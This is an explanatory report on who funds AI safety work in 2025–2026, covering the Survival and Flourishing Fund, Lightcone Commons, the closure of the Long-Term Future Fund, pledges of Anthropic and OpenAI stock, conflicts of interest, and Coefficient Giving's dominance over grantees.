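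In the 2026 round, Tallinn is paying $34.10 million of the recommended total and a new funder, Dustin Moskovitz, is paying $29.03 million. The Future of Life Institute had joined Tallinn as a funder in the second half of 2023, but Manifund describes the 2026 round as SFF's first with more than one funder. Moskovitz's arrival matters more because SFF used to be the main place where an AI safety group could raise a large sum that did not come from him and Cari Tuna. Now he is providing 46% of the money in its main round, although evaluators outside Coefficient Giving advise on how to spend it.

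In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that SFF expected each evaluator to spend 30 hours on over 200 applications in 2026, or about nine minutes per application. He spent longer, already knew many of the applicants, and still felt "starved for time". Evaluators with so little time have to rely on what they already know, which probably favours applicants with friends in the field. Mowshowitz doesn't draw that conclusion, and he views the process positively overall.

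SFF's evaluators don't make the final decisions either. The chief executive of the company that runs SFF's process said in September that it had not taken forward some applications the evaluators recommended. In October SFF withdrew a published recommendation because it objected to the recipient's public statements.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund has tried to reach beyond its usual circle. It advertised for evaluators on LessWrong, and for 2026 it added separate rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, each with its own specialist panel and $2 million to $4 million to spend. According to its 2026 rules, these rounds are partly meant to diversify the organisations it supports. Tallinn funds all three rounds.

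### Lightcone Commons and the end of the Long-Term Future Fund

Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind LessWrong, opened a version of the S-process to other donors in July 2026 through a new platform called Lightcone Commons. Anyone who gives away at least $100,000 a year can join as a funder. Funders may follow the platform's evaluators, bring their own, or choose projects directly, and no funder can veto another's grant. When two funders want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their budgets. For example, if a donor with $4 million wants to give a project up to $100,000 and a donor with $1 million wants to give it up to $150,000, they pay $80,000 and $20,000 of the first $100,000, and the second donor pays the remaining $50,000 alone.

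Nothing in these rules favours the founding network. A Catholic charity or a trade union could join with its own evaluators and never look at anybody else's. But the evaluators already on the platform come overwhelmingly from one milieu. Manifund listed fifteen on 1 November:

- Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former MIRI researcher
- Habryka himself and Robert Mushkatblatt
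- the writers Scott Alexander, Zvi Mowshowitz and Elizabeth Van Nostrand
- Caleb Parikh, who ran the Long-Term Future Fund, and Lowe Lundin, who runs its successor
- Yafah Edelman of Epoch AI, Richard Ngo, formerly of OpenAI, Zach Stein-Perlman and Nathan Young
- Stuart Buck, who came from mainstream research philanthropy and is the clearest outsider

Habryka's launch post also named ten people he hoped to recruit. They included a former Coefficient Giving director and researchers at Redwood Research and Google DeepMind, but nobody from a standards body or a civil rights group.

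Habryka estimates that a funding round takes a donor two or three hours if they bring an evaluator they trust, about ten if they first have to get to know the existing evaluators, and about fifty if they judge the applications themselves. A new donor who has no contacts in the field and can't spend fifty hours will probably rely on the existing evaluators. The platform charges funders 5% on top of their grants, of which the evaluators get 2%, so evaluators earn more when more donors follow them.

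The first round's named funders are Tallinn, Moskovitz, the Long-Term Future Fund, the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, Timothy Telleen-Lawton and Andreas Stuhlmüller. Habryka first expected them to give $15 million to $25 million. By November the platform's estimate was about $45 million, but the platform had not named its grantees or disclosed how much most of the funders gave.

Part of that money came from the Long-Term Future Fund, which was shutting down. The fund had made more than 820 grants since 2017, totalling just under $35 million, many of them to individuals who had no other backer. It closed in August 2026. In *Closing the LTFF*, Parikh writes that its managers wanted to do other work and that other grantmakers now cover much of what it did. He also describes friction with the Centre for Effective Altruism, the fund's legal home. He says that grants to individuals, to companies and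 to work close to politics created legal and reputational risks for the centre, and that he had been shaping his choices around those risks.

About $3.7 million remained. Roughly $2.8 million went to existing applicants, mostly through Lightcone Commons, where Parikh and Habryka would help allocate it. The other $0.9 million seeded the Transformative AI Fund, a successor that EA Funds launched with Lundin in charge and Parikh as an adviser. The old fund closed after nine years, but its money, its applicants and several of its managers stayed within the network. Applicants may still notice a difference in speed or taste.

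Small funds like these can have more influence than their budgets suggest because they decide who gets started. In August 2023, four people gave the research group Timaeus its first $143,000 through Manifund, which lets selected individuals make grants with other people's money. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, the recipient of Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant. Manifund uses this example to raise money, and it chose its best cases. Still, applicants whom small funders reject may never get far enough for a large funder to consider them. If outsiders want to change who works in AI safety, a few million dollars in first grants might do more than the same amount given to established groups.

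### The network's joint share

Including Coefficient Giving's money, the network accounts for 98% of the $566 million in Manifund's table for 2025 and 85% of the $1,852 million for 2026. The only outsider with a figure for 2025 is Schmidt Sciences, at $10 million. The outsiders for 2026 are the OpenAI Foundation ($250 million), Schmidt Sciences ($20 million) and GTR ($10 million). Counting Astralis as an outsider lowers the network's 2026 share to 79%.

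Longview matters even more than Astralis, because it expects to give twice as much. One could argue that Longview, as a donor adviser, only passes on its clients' wishes, and that those clients should count as outsiders until someone shows otherwise. It is also unclear whether AISTOF is independent. Its founder used to manage money at BlackRock, and it doesn't name its donors.

| Who counts as part of the network | Share in 2025 | Share in 2026 |
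|---|---|---|
| Everyone except the OpenAI Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and GTR | 98% | 85% |
| The same, but without Astralis | 98% | 79% |
| The same, but without Astralis, Longview and AISTOF | 85% | 67% |
| Only Coefficient Giving, SFF and Lightcone Commons | 78% | 60% |
| As in the first row, if the OpenAI Foundation gives nothing | 98% | 98% |

The three funders in the fourth row have main donors who are both public and clearly from the network. The difference between 60% and 85% is $463 million, which counts as the network's because of who picks the grants, since the donors are anonymous, mixed or unclear. The 85% figure is the better guide for a group seeking money, which has to persuade the people who pick the grants. The 60% figure is safer for judging who could cut off the field's funding. Even on that narrower count, the network supplies most of the philanthropic money.

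All of these figures count the network as one bloc, which exaggerates its unity. Habryka's evaluators and Coefficient Giving's staff can disagree sharply about a project, and one may fund a group that the other turns down. The shares measure how much of the money people from the same movements hold, not how often those people agree.

Grantees' lists of supporters can suggest that influence is spreading without showing how much each funder gave. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) thanks "a diverse group of leading organizations" for the research nonprofit's 2025 funding and names five principal supporters, but gives no amounts. SFF's share was small, at $919,000, and most of it was a pledge that FAR.AI could collect only by raising matching donations elsewhere. Schmidt Sciences had only about $10 million for all 27 of its projects. Having five supporters is better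 than having one, but we can infer little from the number about what would happen if the largest left.

### Governments and older foundations

Public money is the main source outside the network that Manifund's table leaves out. The largest clearly described pool is the Alignment Project, run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models. The project has more than £27 million (roughly $35 million) for alignment research. It also has private backers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, Schmidt Sciences, AISTOF and Halcyon Futures, which helps people start AI safety organisations. None of them has published what it contributed. Even if every pound counted as outside money and the institute spent it all in 2026, the network's share would still be 83%.

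AI Forge, an American programme, is more clearly separate from the network. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and the National Science Foundation run it, with help from the US government's centre for AI standards. It funds research on how to interpret, control and test AI systems. Each award is worth about $1.5 million over one year, roughly four times the average Schmidt grant in 2025. Professors can win one without dealing with effective altruists. The second call for proposals was open only to American universities, so the independent nonprofits where much of the network works could not apply.

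Britain's research agency ARIA is a partner in another funding call, which offers up to $10 million for work on the safety of systems in which many AIs interact. The other partners are Google DeepMind, Google's charitable arm, Schmidt Sciences and the Cooperative AI Foundation.

Officials may choose much as the network would, especially if they hire from it. Joseph Bloom was an independent researcher when Manifund's grantmakers gave him $25,000 in 2023, and he now leads work on model transparency at the UK AI Security Institute. One career is weak evidence, but a government institute that needs people with experience in AI safety has to recruit from a field that the network largely paid for, so its ideas may come from the network even if its funding is independent.

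Corporate and private newcomers have been less dependable than governments. In October 2026 the chipmaker NVIDIA promised British safety and security researchers computing time it valued at $250 million over five years, or about $50 million a year if they use it all. The AI Safety Fund, which the leading AI companies' trade body started in 2023 with over $10 million, appears to be winding down. The cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb's Navigation Fund once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but Manifund found no sign of the money.

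The big American foundations came to AI funding independently of the founding network. In October 2025 ten of them, including MacArthur, Ford, Mellon and the Omidyar Network, announced a coalition called Humanity AI and pledged $500 million over five years. Its priorities are democracy, education, work, culture and security, and its members have long histories of funding civil rights, journalism and the arts. At an average of $100 million a year, it would be as large as Astralis or Macroscopic. Counting all of it as AI safety funding would lower the network's 2026 share from 85% to about 81%, but AI safety researchers would not count most of its subjects as AI safety. Groups worried about automated welfare decisions can now seek money from funders independent of the network, but groups worried about human extinction will find fewer such funders.

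## Will money from Anthropic and OpenAI spread influence or entrench it?

Money from Anthropic will probably make AI safety groups less dependent on Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, but not much less dependent on the founding network. The OpenAI Foundation is further outside that network, but its wealth is a stake in OpenAI, one of the companies that AI safety groups have to watch. Both are forecasts, because most of the money is still in company shares.

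### Three pools of Anthropic stock

Anthropic went public in November 2026. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that the company priced its shares at $83 on 18 November, raising a record $81.3 billion at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Trading opened the next day at $111.50, but the price had fallen to $87.64 by 23 November. Three pools of this stock are meant for charity, and their value moves with the share price, so any estimate of it holds only for the day it was made.

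The largest pool belongs to Anthropic's seven co-founders, who have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, set out the pledge in a January 2026 essay, arguing that people who get rich from AI have a responsibility to deal with its economic effects. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, counts about 1.69 billion founder shares and values the pledge at $79.4 billion, using the price from the last private funding round. A month later the Associated Press put it at $112 billion, as Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Both estimates fit the same number of shares and differ only in the share price. Nobody can enforce the pledges, which Anthropic's filing with the US securities regulator calls "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The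 founders have yet to decide on recipients or dates, and they can't sell most of their shares for up to a year.

The second pool comes from employees, about half of whom take part in Anthropic's donation programme. The company adds three shares for each one a longer-serving employee pledges, and one for each share a newer employee pledges. TechCrunch estimated on 19 November that staff had pledged about $23 billion in stock, which Anthropic would match with about $53 billion. Those figures imply an average match of 2.3 to 1, with roughly 65% of the pledged stock coming from longer-serving employees. If the matching shares go to the same recipients as the employee's own gift, those employees will direct nearly 80% of the combined pool. Early staff are probably more likely than recent hires to have come through effective altruism, in which case the matching rule gives the founding network more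 influence over where the money goes.

Anthropic itself owns the third pool, the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. It holds 846.8 million shares, or 5% of the company, and the board may add another 2% for each 50% rise in Anthropic's value above a baseline. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) suggests large donations to traditional nonprofits or direct payments to particular groups of people, and its main example is AI's effect on workers. The announcement describes safety research as in-house work, so the fund may do little for independent safety groups.

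| Pool, in $ billion | At $83 (offer price) | At $87.64 (23 November) | At about $95 (19 November) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' 80% pledge | 112 | 118 | 128 |
| Employees' pledged shares | 20 | 21 | 23 |
| Company match | 46 | 49 | 53 |
| Public Benefit Fund | 70 | 74 | 80 |

TechCrunch's widely repeated total of $156 billion comes from valuing the last three rows at about $95, and it leaves out the founders. Including the founders, the four rows total roughly $260 billion at the 23 November price. The funders in Manifund's table expect to give AI safety $1.85 billion in 2026.

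Anthropic's founders will lose very little power by giving their shares away. Through a jointly owned company they hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and Sataua notes that a founder could give away 98% of a personal stake and still help cast those votes. Anthropic's match is in non-voting stock. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that two irrevocable proxies filed with the offering let Dario Amodei vote the shares of two charities.

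### How much might reach AI safety

A small fraction of this wealth would change who funds the field. Suppose Anthropic's employees gave $1 billion a year to AI safety, about 1.4% of their pledged and matched stock at the 23 November price. With that added to the 2026 figures, Coefficient Giving's present funds would supply 35% of the money rather than 54%, whoever advised the employees. The network's joint share, now 85%, would rise to 90% if its own advisers chose the recipients and fall to 55% if only outsiders did.

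The choice of adviser therefore matters more than the number of new donors, and the network has a head start. On 30 October Coefficient Giving named a managing director to expand its advice to major philanthropists, according to Manifund, and Longview already advises such donors full-time. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, said in July that he did not expect it "to play an overwhelmingly dominant role". He may well be right about his own organisation, but new donors at Anthropic will find few advisers on AI safety outside the founding network. Anthropic's partners in the giving programme include Daffy, which runs donor-advised funds. These accounts let people give shares now and choose charities later, with no deadline for paying the money out.

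Much of the money may not go to AI safety. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, predicts that billions will go to effective altruism, because Anthropic is "basically an EA organization". Even if that happens, AI safety could receive only a minor share, because effective altruists also give heavily to global health and animal welfare. Pollard found charities in both fields preparing for a windfall, and also reports that at least one Anthropic co-founder will donate to Trump Accounts, a federal savings programme for children that is not a typical effective altruist cause.

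Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) complains that the movement's money increasingly goes to other effective altruists. This complaint fits AI safety, where the funders and many of the recipients have developed alongside each other, better than it fits the movement's giving as a whole. A week after the article appeared, Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures announced a commitment to programmes recommended by GiveWell, a charity evaluator. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, puts their support for these programmes at $4.5 billion over three years, including $2 billion for expanded malaria work. GiveWell belongs to the same circles, but the money pays for health programmes in poor countries.

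### The loop that critics describe

Critics worry most about a circle of influence. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* (2026), an essay in the newsletter Inside the Black Box, argues that effective altruism steers talented people into AI companies, whose success makes them rich, and that they then give through the movement's own advisers to the bodies that assess those companies. On this account, groups whose work suits the industry prosper and groups whose conclusions would constrain it struggle, without anyone having to plan it. The evidence is much better for some parts of this account than for others.

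The movement's ideas did lead people to Anthropic, at least at the top. Pollard retells co-founder Jared Kaplan's story of sharing a car with Dario Amodei when both were doctoral students and discussing which charities could do the most good. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who worked on AI risk at Open Philanthropy, moved to Anthropic in late 2025. But the company now has about 5,300 employees, and we can't infer from stories about its founders what most of them believe or where they will give.

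The best-documented tie is Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic. His wife, Daniela Amodei, is one of Anthropic's co-founders. Each co-founder holds about 240 million shares, according to *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026), so her stake was worth about $21 billion on 23 November, before any gifts. The person who did most to build the field's largest grantmaker therefore draws a salary from a company that its grantees study, and his family owns a very large stake in that company.

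That is a serious conflict of interest for anyone still choosing grants, but Karnofsky now works for the company and Berger runs the grantmaker. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* found no evidence that Karnofsky's job at Anthropic had influenced Coefficient Giving's decisions. It also says that no mechanism exists to prevent such influence, a much stronger claim that it makes without examining the grantmaker's internal rules. (The essay is also careless with figures. It gives $336 million as Coefficient Giving's total for all causes, while Pollard gives more than $8 billion.) Influence through friendships is more plausible. Karnofsky has acknowledged that many of the grantmaker's employees are "socially integrated into the AI safety community", and people can absorb their friends' view of a company without being asked to.

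Most gifts from Anthropic's employees to the organizations that assess the company are still to come, because many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares before spring 2027. But Anthropic's early investors have been giving for years. Jaan Tallinn led the company's $124 million funding round in May 2021 and is the main funder of SaferAI, which scores AI companies on their safety practices. An Anthropic researcher sits on SaferAI's advisory board and comments on how it calculates the scores. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that SaferAI publishes no policy on disclosing conflicts of interest.

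SaferAI's scores give little sign that money from an Anthropic investor has made it more lenient towards the company. SaferAI has downgraded Anthropic three times, from 2.2 to 1.9 and then to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5. Anthropic still consistently comes first, which could mean that it is safer than its rivals or that the criteria reward what it does well. Scores from a body that has no ties to Anthropic and uses its own criteria would help to separate the two explanations.

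Criticism of a rival is weaker evidence of independence than criticism of a company the donor has invested in. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic too, and Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, points out that Coefficient Giving funds Redwood Research, which investigated a security breach involving OpenAI. That investigation is valuable, but a donor with money in Anthropic had nothing to lose from it. Wealth from Anthropic could even make the field harder on OpenAI than on Anthropic, and a count of critical reports wouldn't show this unless it separated them by company.

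The bigger danger may be that donors' interests decide which groups get started. An assessor can be honest and still exist only because its questions interested people who work at AI companies. Tallinn's record counts against the critics on this point. Manifund lists speed limits for AI, liability laws, veto committees and off-switches among his priorities at the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and all of them could hurt a company he invested in. It is less clear whether thousands of employees would fund limits on their own employer. They have more to lose than he does, because their jobs also depend on it.

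### Is effective altruism too close to the industry to restrain it?

In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Connor Williams (2026) argues that effective altruism has grown too close to AI companies and is too open to handing the future to AI. Williams, writing in the magazine AI Frontiers the day after the share sale, wants humanists to lead instead.

The charge of closeness can hold even if no one is corrupt. A binding limit on training more powerful models would probably lower Anthropic's share price. If the price halved, the employees' $70 billion in pledged and matched stock would be worth $35 billion, and safety groups that relied on it would, by campaigning for the limit, have helped cut their own budgets. They might still campaign for it, but their boards and donors would know the cost in advance.

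Some of the network's institutions have tried to separate their money from the industry's. A spokesperson said Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit from it. They have not named the nonprofit, so outsiders can't tell who will benefit or what the recipients do.

Coefficient Giving adopted a broader rule on 22 October 2026. It sometimes invests in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies, and by default it and Good Ventures will now donate the resulting shares to the Against Malaria Foundation. According to Manifund, the rule is meant to keep Coefficient Giving's funding of AI policy free of any financial interest in the companies affected. The foundation is a sensible recipient because it buys bed nets and has no role in AI policy. It welcomed the commitment in *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity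 investments* (2026). Manifund reports that the investments could total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027.

The rule addresses only part of the problem Williams raised. It stops the grantmaker from profiting when one of its investments rises in value. It doesn't cover the personal shares of the donors Coefficient Giving advises, or the family ties of the people who built it. If Anthropic's staff become major clients of Coefficient Giving's advisory service, its influence will grow with Anthropic's share price even though it owns none of the stock.

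Astralis goes further by refusing money from AI companies' employees. A ban on corporate donations alone would let through nearly all the new money from Anthropic's people. METR, which tests powerful models before their release, takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations and has deliberately sought a range of donors, including the Pew Charitable Trusts. But it still needs the companies' permission to test unreleased models, and no law requires them to give it. A company could withdraw METR's access after an unwelcome report, even if every donor kept funding METR.

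AI Frontiers, the magazine that published Williams, is a small piece of evidence on the other side, because Open Philanthropy's money did not keep it silent about effective altruism. The Center for AI Safety launched the magazine, and *Who Funds the Watchdogs* says that the center got nearly half its operating revenue from Open Philanthropy in 2022 and 2023.

Williams's second charge is harder to make against the movement as a whole. Some of its funders, such as Macroscopic, are interested in the welfare of AI systems. But someone can worry that machines might suffer and still want people to stay in charge of them. Eliezer Yudkowsky's branch of the network has also spent two decades warning that AI could exterminate humanity. The charge of closeness is stronger. Grantmakers can write rules for their own investments, but nobody can impose such rules on thousands of private donors.

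### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation's wealth is on the same scale. After OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the foundation held about 26% of the company, a stake then worth around $130 billion. That stake already belongs to a nonprofit, whereas the Anthropic founders have only promised to give their money away. But Manifund expects the foundation to give $250 million to AI safety in 2026, which is about 0.2% of the stake's value at the time of the restructuring.

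The foundation has announced money much faster than it has paid it out. Manifund, citing Inside Philanthropy, reports that by late September the foundation had made seven commitments worth $815 million across all its programmes and had paid out nearly $200 million. Its target of $1 billion within a year counts approved grants, including those not yet paid. As of 1 November, it had not published a list of its "AI resilience" grants.

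"Resilience" also covers more than AI safety usually does. The programme includes defences against biological and cyber attacks, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. If half of the expected $250 million went to work that AI safety researchers would not count as AI safety, the founding network's share of 2026 philanthropy would be 91% rather than 85%.

The foundation's known staff mostly come from outside the network. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, runs the resilience team, which had only two other publicly named members. Divya Siddarth co-founded the Collective Intelligence Project, which looks for ways to give the public a say over AI. Dan Wattendorf, who leads the biological work, once ran programmes at DARPA and the Gates Foundation. In July the foundation also hired Michael Belinsky, who had led AI safety funding at Schmidt Sciences. Some of that programme's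 advisers come from the network, so Belinsky is somewhat familiar with the network's judgement, though he doesn't have to follow it.

The foundation's next hires could change this. It is looking for a programme officer for AI model safety, and *Who Funds the Watchdogs* cites a count of only a few dozen AI safety grantmakers worldwide. Most of them learned the job at funders in the founding network, so the new officer may well come from there too. AI safety groups have no way to apply to the foundation, so its staff's existing contacts matter even more.

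For now, the OpenAI Foundation is better thought of as independent of effective altruists but dependent on OpenAI. Its endowment rises and falls with the company's value, an OpenAI founder runs the relevant programme, and the two boards overlap. If an evaluator of OpenAI's models depended on the foundation's grants, it would have a more direct conflict of interest than SaferAI has with Tallinn. The missing list of grants would show whether the foundation funds such an evaluator, and whether it has backed groups that Coefficient Giving turned down.

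## How does a dominant funder shape the organisations that depend on it?

Coefficient Giving supplies more than half of the philanthropic funding for AI safety, so it can change what other groups work on without giving them orders or taking seats on their boards. The evidence for this is good in cases where it has withdrawn money or published a call for proposals. The evidence that groups censor themselves to keep the funder happy is mostly anecdotal.

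Economists call a market with one main buyer a monopsony. For example, a town's only large employer can pay low wages because workers have few other places to work. In July 2026 Jack Lewars, who runs the donor advisory firm Ultra Philanthropy, applied the idea to Coefficient Giving. He argued that two organisations of its present size would be better than one twice as big. He considers funding too concentrated if no other funder could become a group's main supporter when the current one left, and he thinks this is true of a large number of Coefficient Giving's grantees.

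The comparison with a company town is imperfect, because a sole employer normally underpays, while Coefficient Giving encourages its strongest grantees to plan for larger budgets, more computing power and higher salaries. Lewars worries about the funder's control over the work. Some groups can't survive without its money, so their staff plan around its likely opinions. Its priorities also influence which proposals people write, and the whole field can miss what it overlooks, because no funder of similar size is making different choices. Lewars admits to a conflict of interest, since he manages a small grant fund and his firm could gain clients if donors looked beyond the established grantmakers.

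### Dependence for survival

The danger of relying on one funder rises faster than that funder's share of the budget. If a group loses a funder that supplied half its money, its other donors must double their gifts to keep the budget level. If the funder supplied 80%, they must give five times as much, and at 90%, ten times. The Shrimp Welfare Project, an animal charity, said in a 2024 forum thread, *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift*, that Open Philanthropy supplied 80% to 90% of its funding.

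The clearest test of dependence so far came in June 2024, when Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding a handful of "sub-causes", which made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area. The foundation stressed that it, not Open Philanthropy's staff, had made the decision. In the forum post *An update from Good Ventures*, Berger (2024) apologised to the grantees and called heavy reliance on one funder a "structural risk".

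Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind LessWrong, was among the organisations that lost funding. Longterm Wiki's *Lightcone Infrastructure* records $4.5 million over two years from September 2022. Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support 2023* adds $2.96 million over another two years, but $370,000 of that was already an "exit grant" for work other than LessWrong and new projects. The funding then stopped, and Pollock's *What Lightcone Infrastructure's financial crunch tells us* quotes an appeal in which Lightcone said that two of its three biggest funders had gone. Lightcone also believed that most Open Philanthropy staff working on AI safety still thought LessWrong very much worth funding, which would mean that the donor overruled his own grantmakers.

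In the comments under Berger's post, Dustin Moskovitz wrote that he couldn't know every grantee but couldn't escape responsibility for them, and that he did not "sufficiently trust" Open Philanthropy's judgement on the matter. Many readers assumed that he was protecting his reputation, but he replied that controversial grants also drained his energy and attention and reduced his political influence. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, called the policy a blacklist because it shut out groups for their links to the rationalist community, even when they worked on AI safety. Moskovitz did not much dispute that description, but he defended the policy, saying that he had tried a narrower approach first and that "broad strokes" had proved necessary.

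They and others disputed whether the withdrawal also covered right-of-centre groups. Habryka said it did, and someone replied in the 2024 thread that this was false. Other participants pointed to a 2021 grant to a justice project at the American Conservative Union, but that was three years before the withdrawal. Better evidence came in October 2025, when an update to Berger's post said that Good Ventures would now consider "a wider range" of right-of-centre AI policy work, so it had been restricting such work to some extent. The same update reopened funding for research on whether AI systems could have moral standing.

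Other donors replaced only some of the money. The Navigation Fund covered the Shrimp Welfare Project's gap to the end of 2026, which gave the project about one extra year. Leaf, which works with high-school students, was still short of money in late 2024. Lightcone Infrastructure kept the support of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and also sought donations from the public. Its *Our 2026 Fundraiser* shows $1.46 million raised towards a goal of $2 million. Lightcone survived the loss of one donor from the founding network partly because it had another, Jaan Tallinn.

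Resolution, the new alignment research group, depends entirely on Coefficient Giving for funding for now, and plans to look for other funders once it has results. The $160 million grant consists of a base of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on Resolution's hiring and its need for computing power. SFF's entire main round for 2026 would cover 58% of the base. Of the other funders in Manifund's table, only the OpenAI Foundation and Longview expect to give the whole field more than $160 million this year. Resolution would fail Lewars's test, but a new organisation needs an initial funder. Coefficient Giving took six weeks from the first conversation to a confirmed grant, and a coalition of five funders would probably have taken longer.

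A second funder also protects a group less if both funders could lose their money at once. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are both heavily exposed to the value of AI companies, and asks what would happen if the leading companies lost 80% of their value within two years. A group funded by both men could then lose both sources of funding.

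### Guessing what the funder wants

Lewars reports that he has sat in strategy meetings where people asked "what will Coefficient Giving think of that?" He doesn't say how often, or whether anyone changed a plan as a result. The question is normal, since any business asks what its largest customer will think. It does harm when it leads a group to give up work it believes in that another donor might have paid for.

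The events of 2024 are somewhat better evidence. Habryka said he had heard from several organisations that Open Philanthropy had hinted they might lose all their funding if they did any work on an excluded subject. In the exchange under Berger's post, Moskovitz accepted that "there is empirically a chilling effect from my decisions", said he had not intended it, and promised to try to reduce it. Donors rarely concede this in public, although Moskovitz was relying on Habryka's impressions and the two seem to have been talking mainly about Open Philanthropy's own staff.

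Habryka also said Open Philanthropy's staff had discouraged him from building alternatives to it. He had worked on SFF and then on Lightspeed Grants, which he designed to let donors besides Tallinn use a similar process. He said Open Philanthropy declined to pay for the development and running costs, and that people close to it treated the work as a waste of time. One commenter thought the refusal reasonable, because a fund that Open Philanthropy paid for would hardly be independent of it. Habryka replied that he had never asked Open Philanthropy for money to regrant. Moskovitz said he was sorry to hear this and accepted "a good deal of responsibility" for the time lost.

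This account comes from one man, who had lost his funding. But if he is right, the dominant funder helped keep itself dominant, apparently without anyone planning it. Nobody has surveyed grantees about the projects they dropped, so the size of the effect is unknown.

### Calls for proposals that define the work

In autumn 2024, 22tom sorted Open Philanthropy's grants for technical AI safety by subject. Of the $28 million in such grants so far that year, about $19 million (68%) went to evaluations and benchmarks, which are tests of what AI models can do. Most of those grants came from a single call for proposals. 22tom spent a few hours on the analysis, relied on little more than the grants' names in most cases, and says it contains errors.

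The 68% is uncertain because it was calculated before the year ended. Coefficient Giving later put its technical grants for 2024 at $46 million. If both counts cover the same kind of grant, the final share was between 41% and 81%, depending on what the $18 million missing from the earlier count paid for. The share was also high because grants for other technical work fell from $62 million in 2022 to $43 million in 2023 and a projected $11 million in 2024. Had they stayed at the 2022 level, the $19 million would have been only 23% of the total.

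A call for proposals like this attracts researchers from well outside the funder's usual circle. *Thoughts on these $1M and $500k AI safety grants* (defun, 2024) reports that Princeton University received $1,045,620 for a benchmark that tests AI agents on software engineering. defun objected that at least two of the grants went to professors who were themselves developing agents, so safety money might be speeding up the technology. 22tom worried instead that the field would learn a great deal about when dangerous systems will arrive but have no way to stop anyone from building them. Both objections concern what Open Philanthropy chose to fund when it wrote the call.

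Its later call for technical research was much broader, offering about $40 million across 21 research directions, from detecting deceptive behaviour to theoretical work on how models learn, according to the grant-listing site Granted AI. This gave applicants far more choice than a call on a single subject, though the funder still chose the subjects.

In AI governance, Coefficient Giving now designs some of the organisations it funds. It closed its open call on 25 January 2026 so that staff could spend more time "proactively identifying and addressing gaps", as quoted by Granted AI. In May, Luke Muehlhauser, who leads its governance work, explained that staff identify something that is missing, outline an organisation to provide it, search for a founder and help that person start quickly. His examples included a credible scorecard for AI companies and more specialised outside auditors. In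 September, Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* (2026) began a public search for founders.

Muehlhauser gives a fair reason for the change, which is that nobody had sent in a good application to fill some important gaps. But an open call also alerts a funder to problems that its own staff have missed. When staff decide both what is missing and who should supply it, their mistakes are harder to catch, so Lewars's argument about blind spots is strongest here. Lewars thinks that several capable people will correct one another better in separate organisations than in one office. He also doubts that a single funder can judge $100,000 grants and $100 million grants equally well, because they need different amounts of checking and tolerance for failure.

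Coefficient Giving also influences how large its grantees become. It says it is especially proud of cases where its staff encouraged grantees to come back with bigger plans, and gives Epoch AI as one example. Epoch's new funding of $68 million over three years is nearly three times as much per year as it got over the previous four. Growing this way makes a group more capable, but also harder for other funders to support.

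### Does the money stay inside the movement?

Jacob Davis, writing in Jacobin in November 2026, argues that effective altruism has become mainly a way of supporting its own members. He counts about $840 million in Coefficient Giving grants for 2025. Nearly $490 million (58%) went to long-term and existential risk, mostly AI safety, and about $150 million (18%) to global health and development. He sees the conferences, think tanks and fellowships it funds as a "playground and safety net" for a small, privileged group.

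This was out of date within the year as a description of Coefficient Giving's whole budget. Reid puts its 2026 commitment to GiveWell's recommendations at $1 billion, about the same as its planned spending on AI. Davis also argues that AI safety can't be a neglected problem when Anthropic is worth $1.5 trillion. That figure is what investors will pay for a company that builds AI, and is weak evidence of how much anyone spends on making AI safe.

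His main claim does better when one looks only at AI safety. Coefficient Giving has named four large recipients for 2026.

| Recipient | Grant | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | $160 million | New nonprofit under Geoffrey Irving, who made his career at AI companies and the UK AI Security Institute |
| Redwood Research | More than $70 million over two years | Founding network |
| Epoch AI | $68 million over three years | Founding network |
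| Institute for mathematicians | $10 million to start | Jacob Tsimerman, a winner of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics |

None of the four is a university or an institute that existed before the field did. Tsimerman's is the only one that clearly began outside the network, and it accounts for 3% of the $308 million. Resolution is harder to classify. Irving's career was mostly outside the network, but the group has absorbed Timaeus, which started on small grants from within it. If Resolution counts as an outsider, the outsiders' share rises to 55%.

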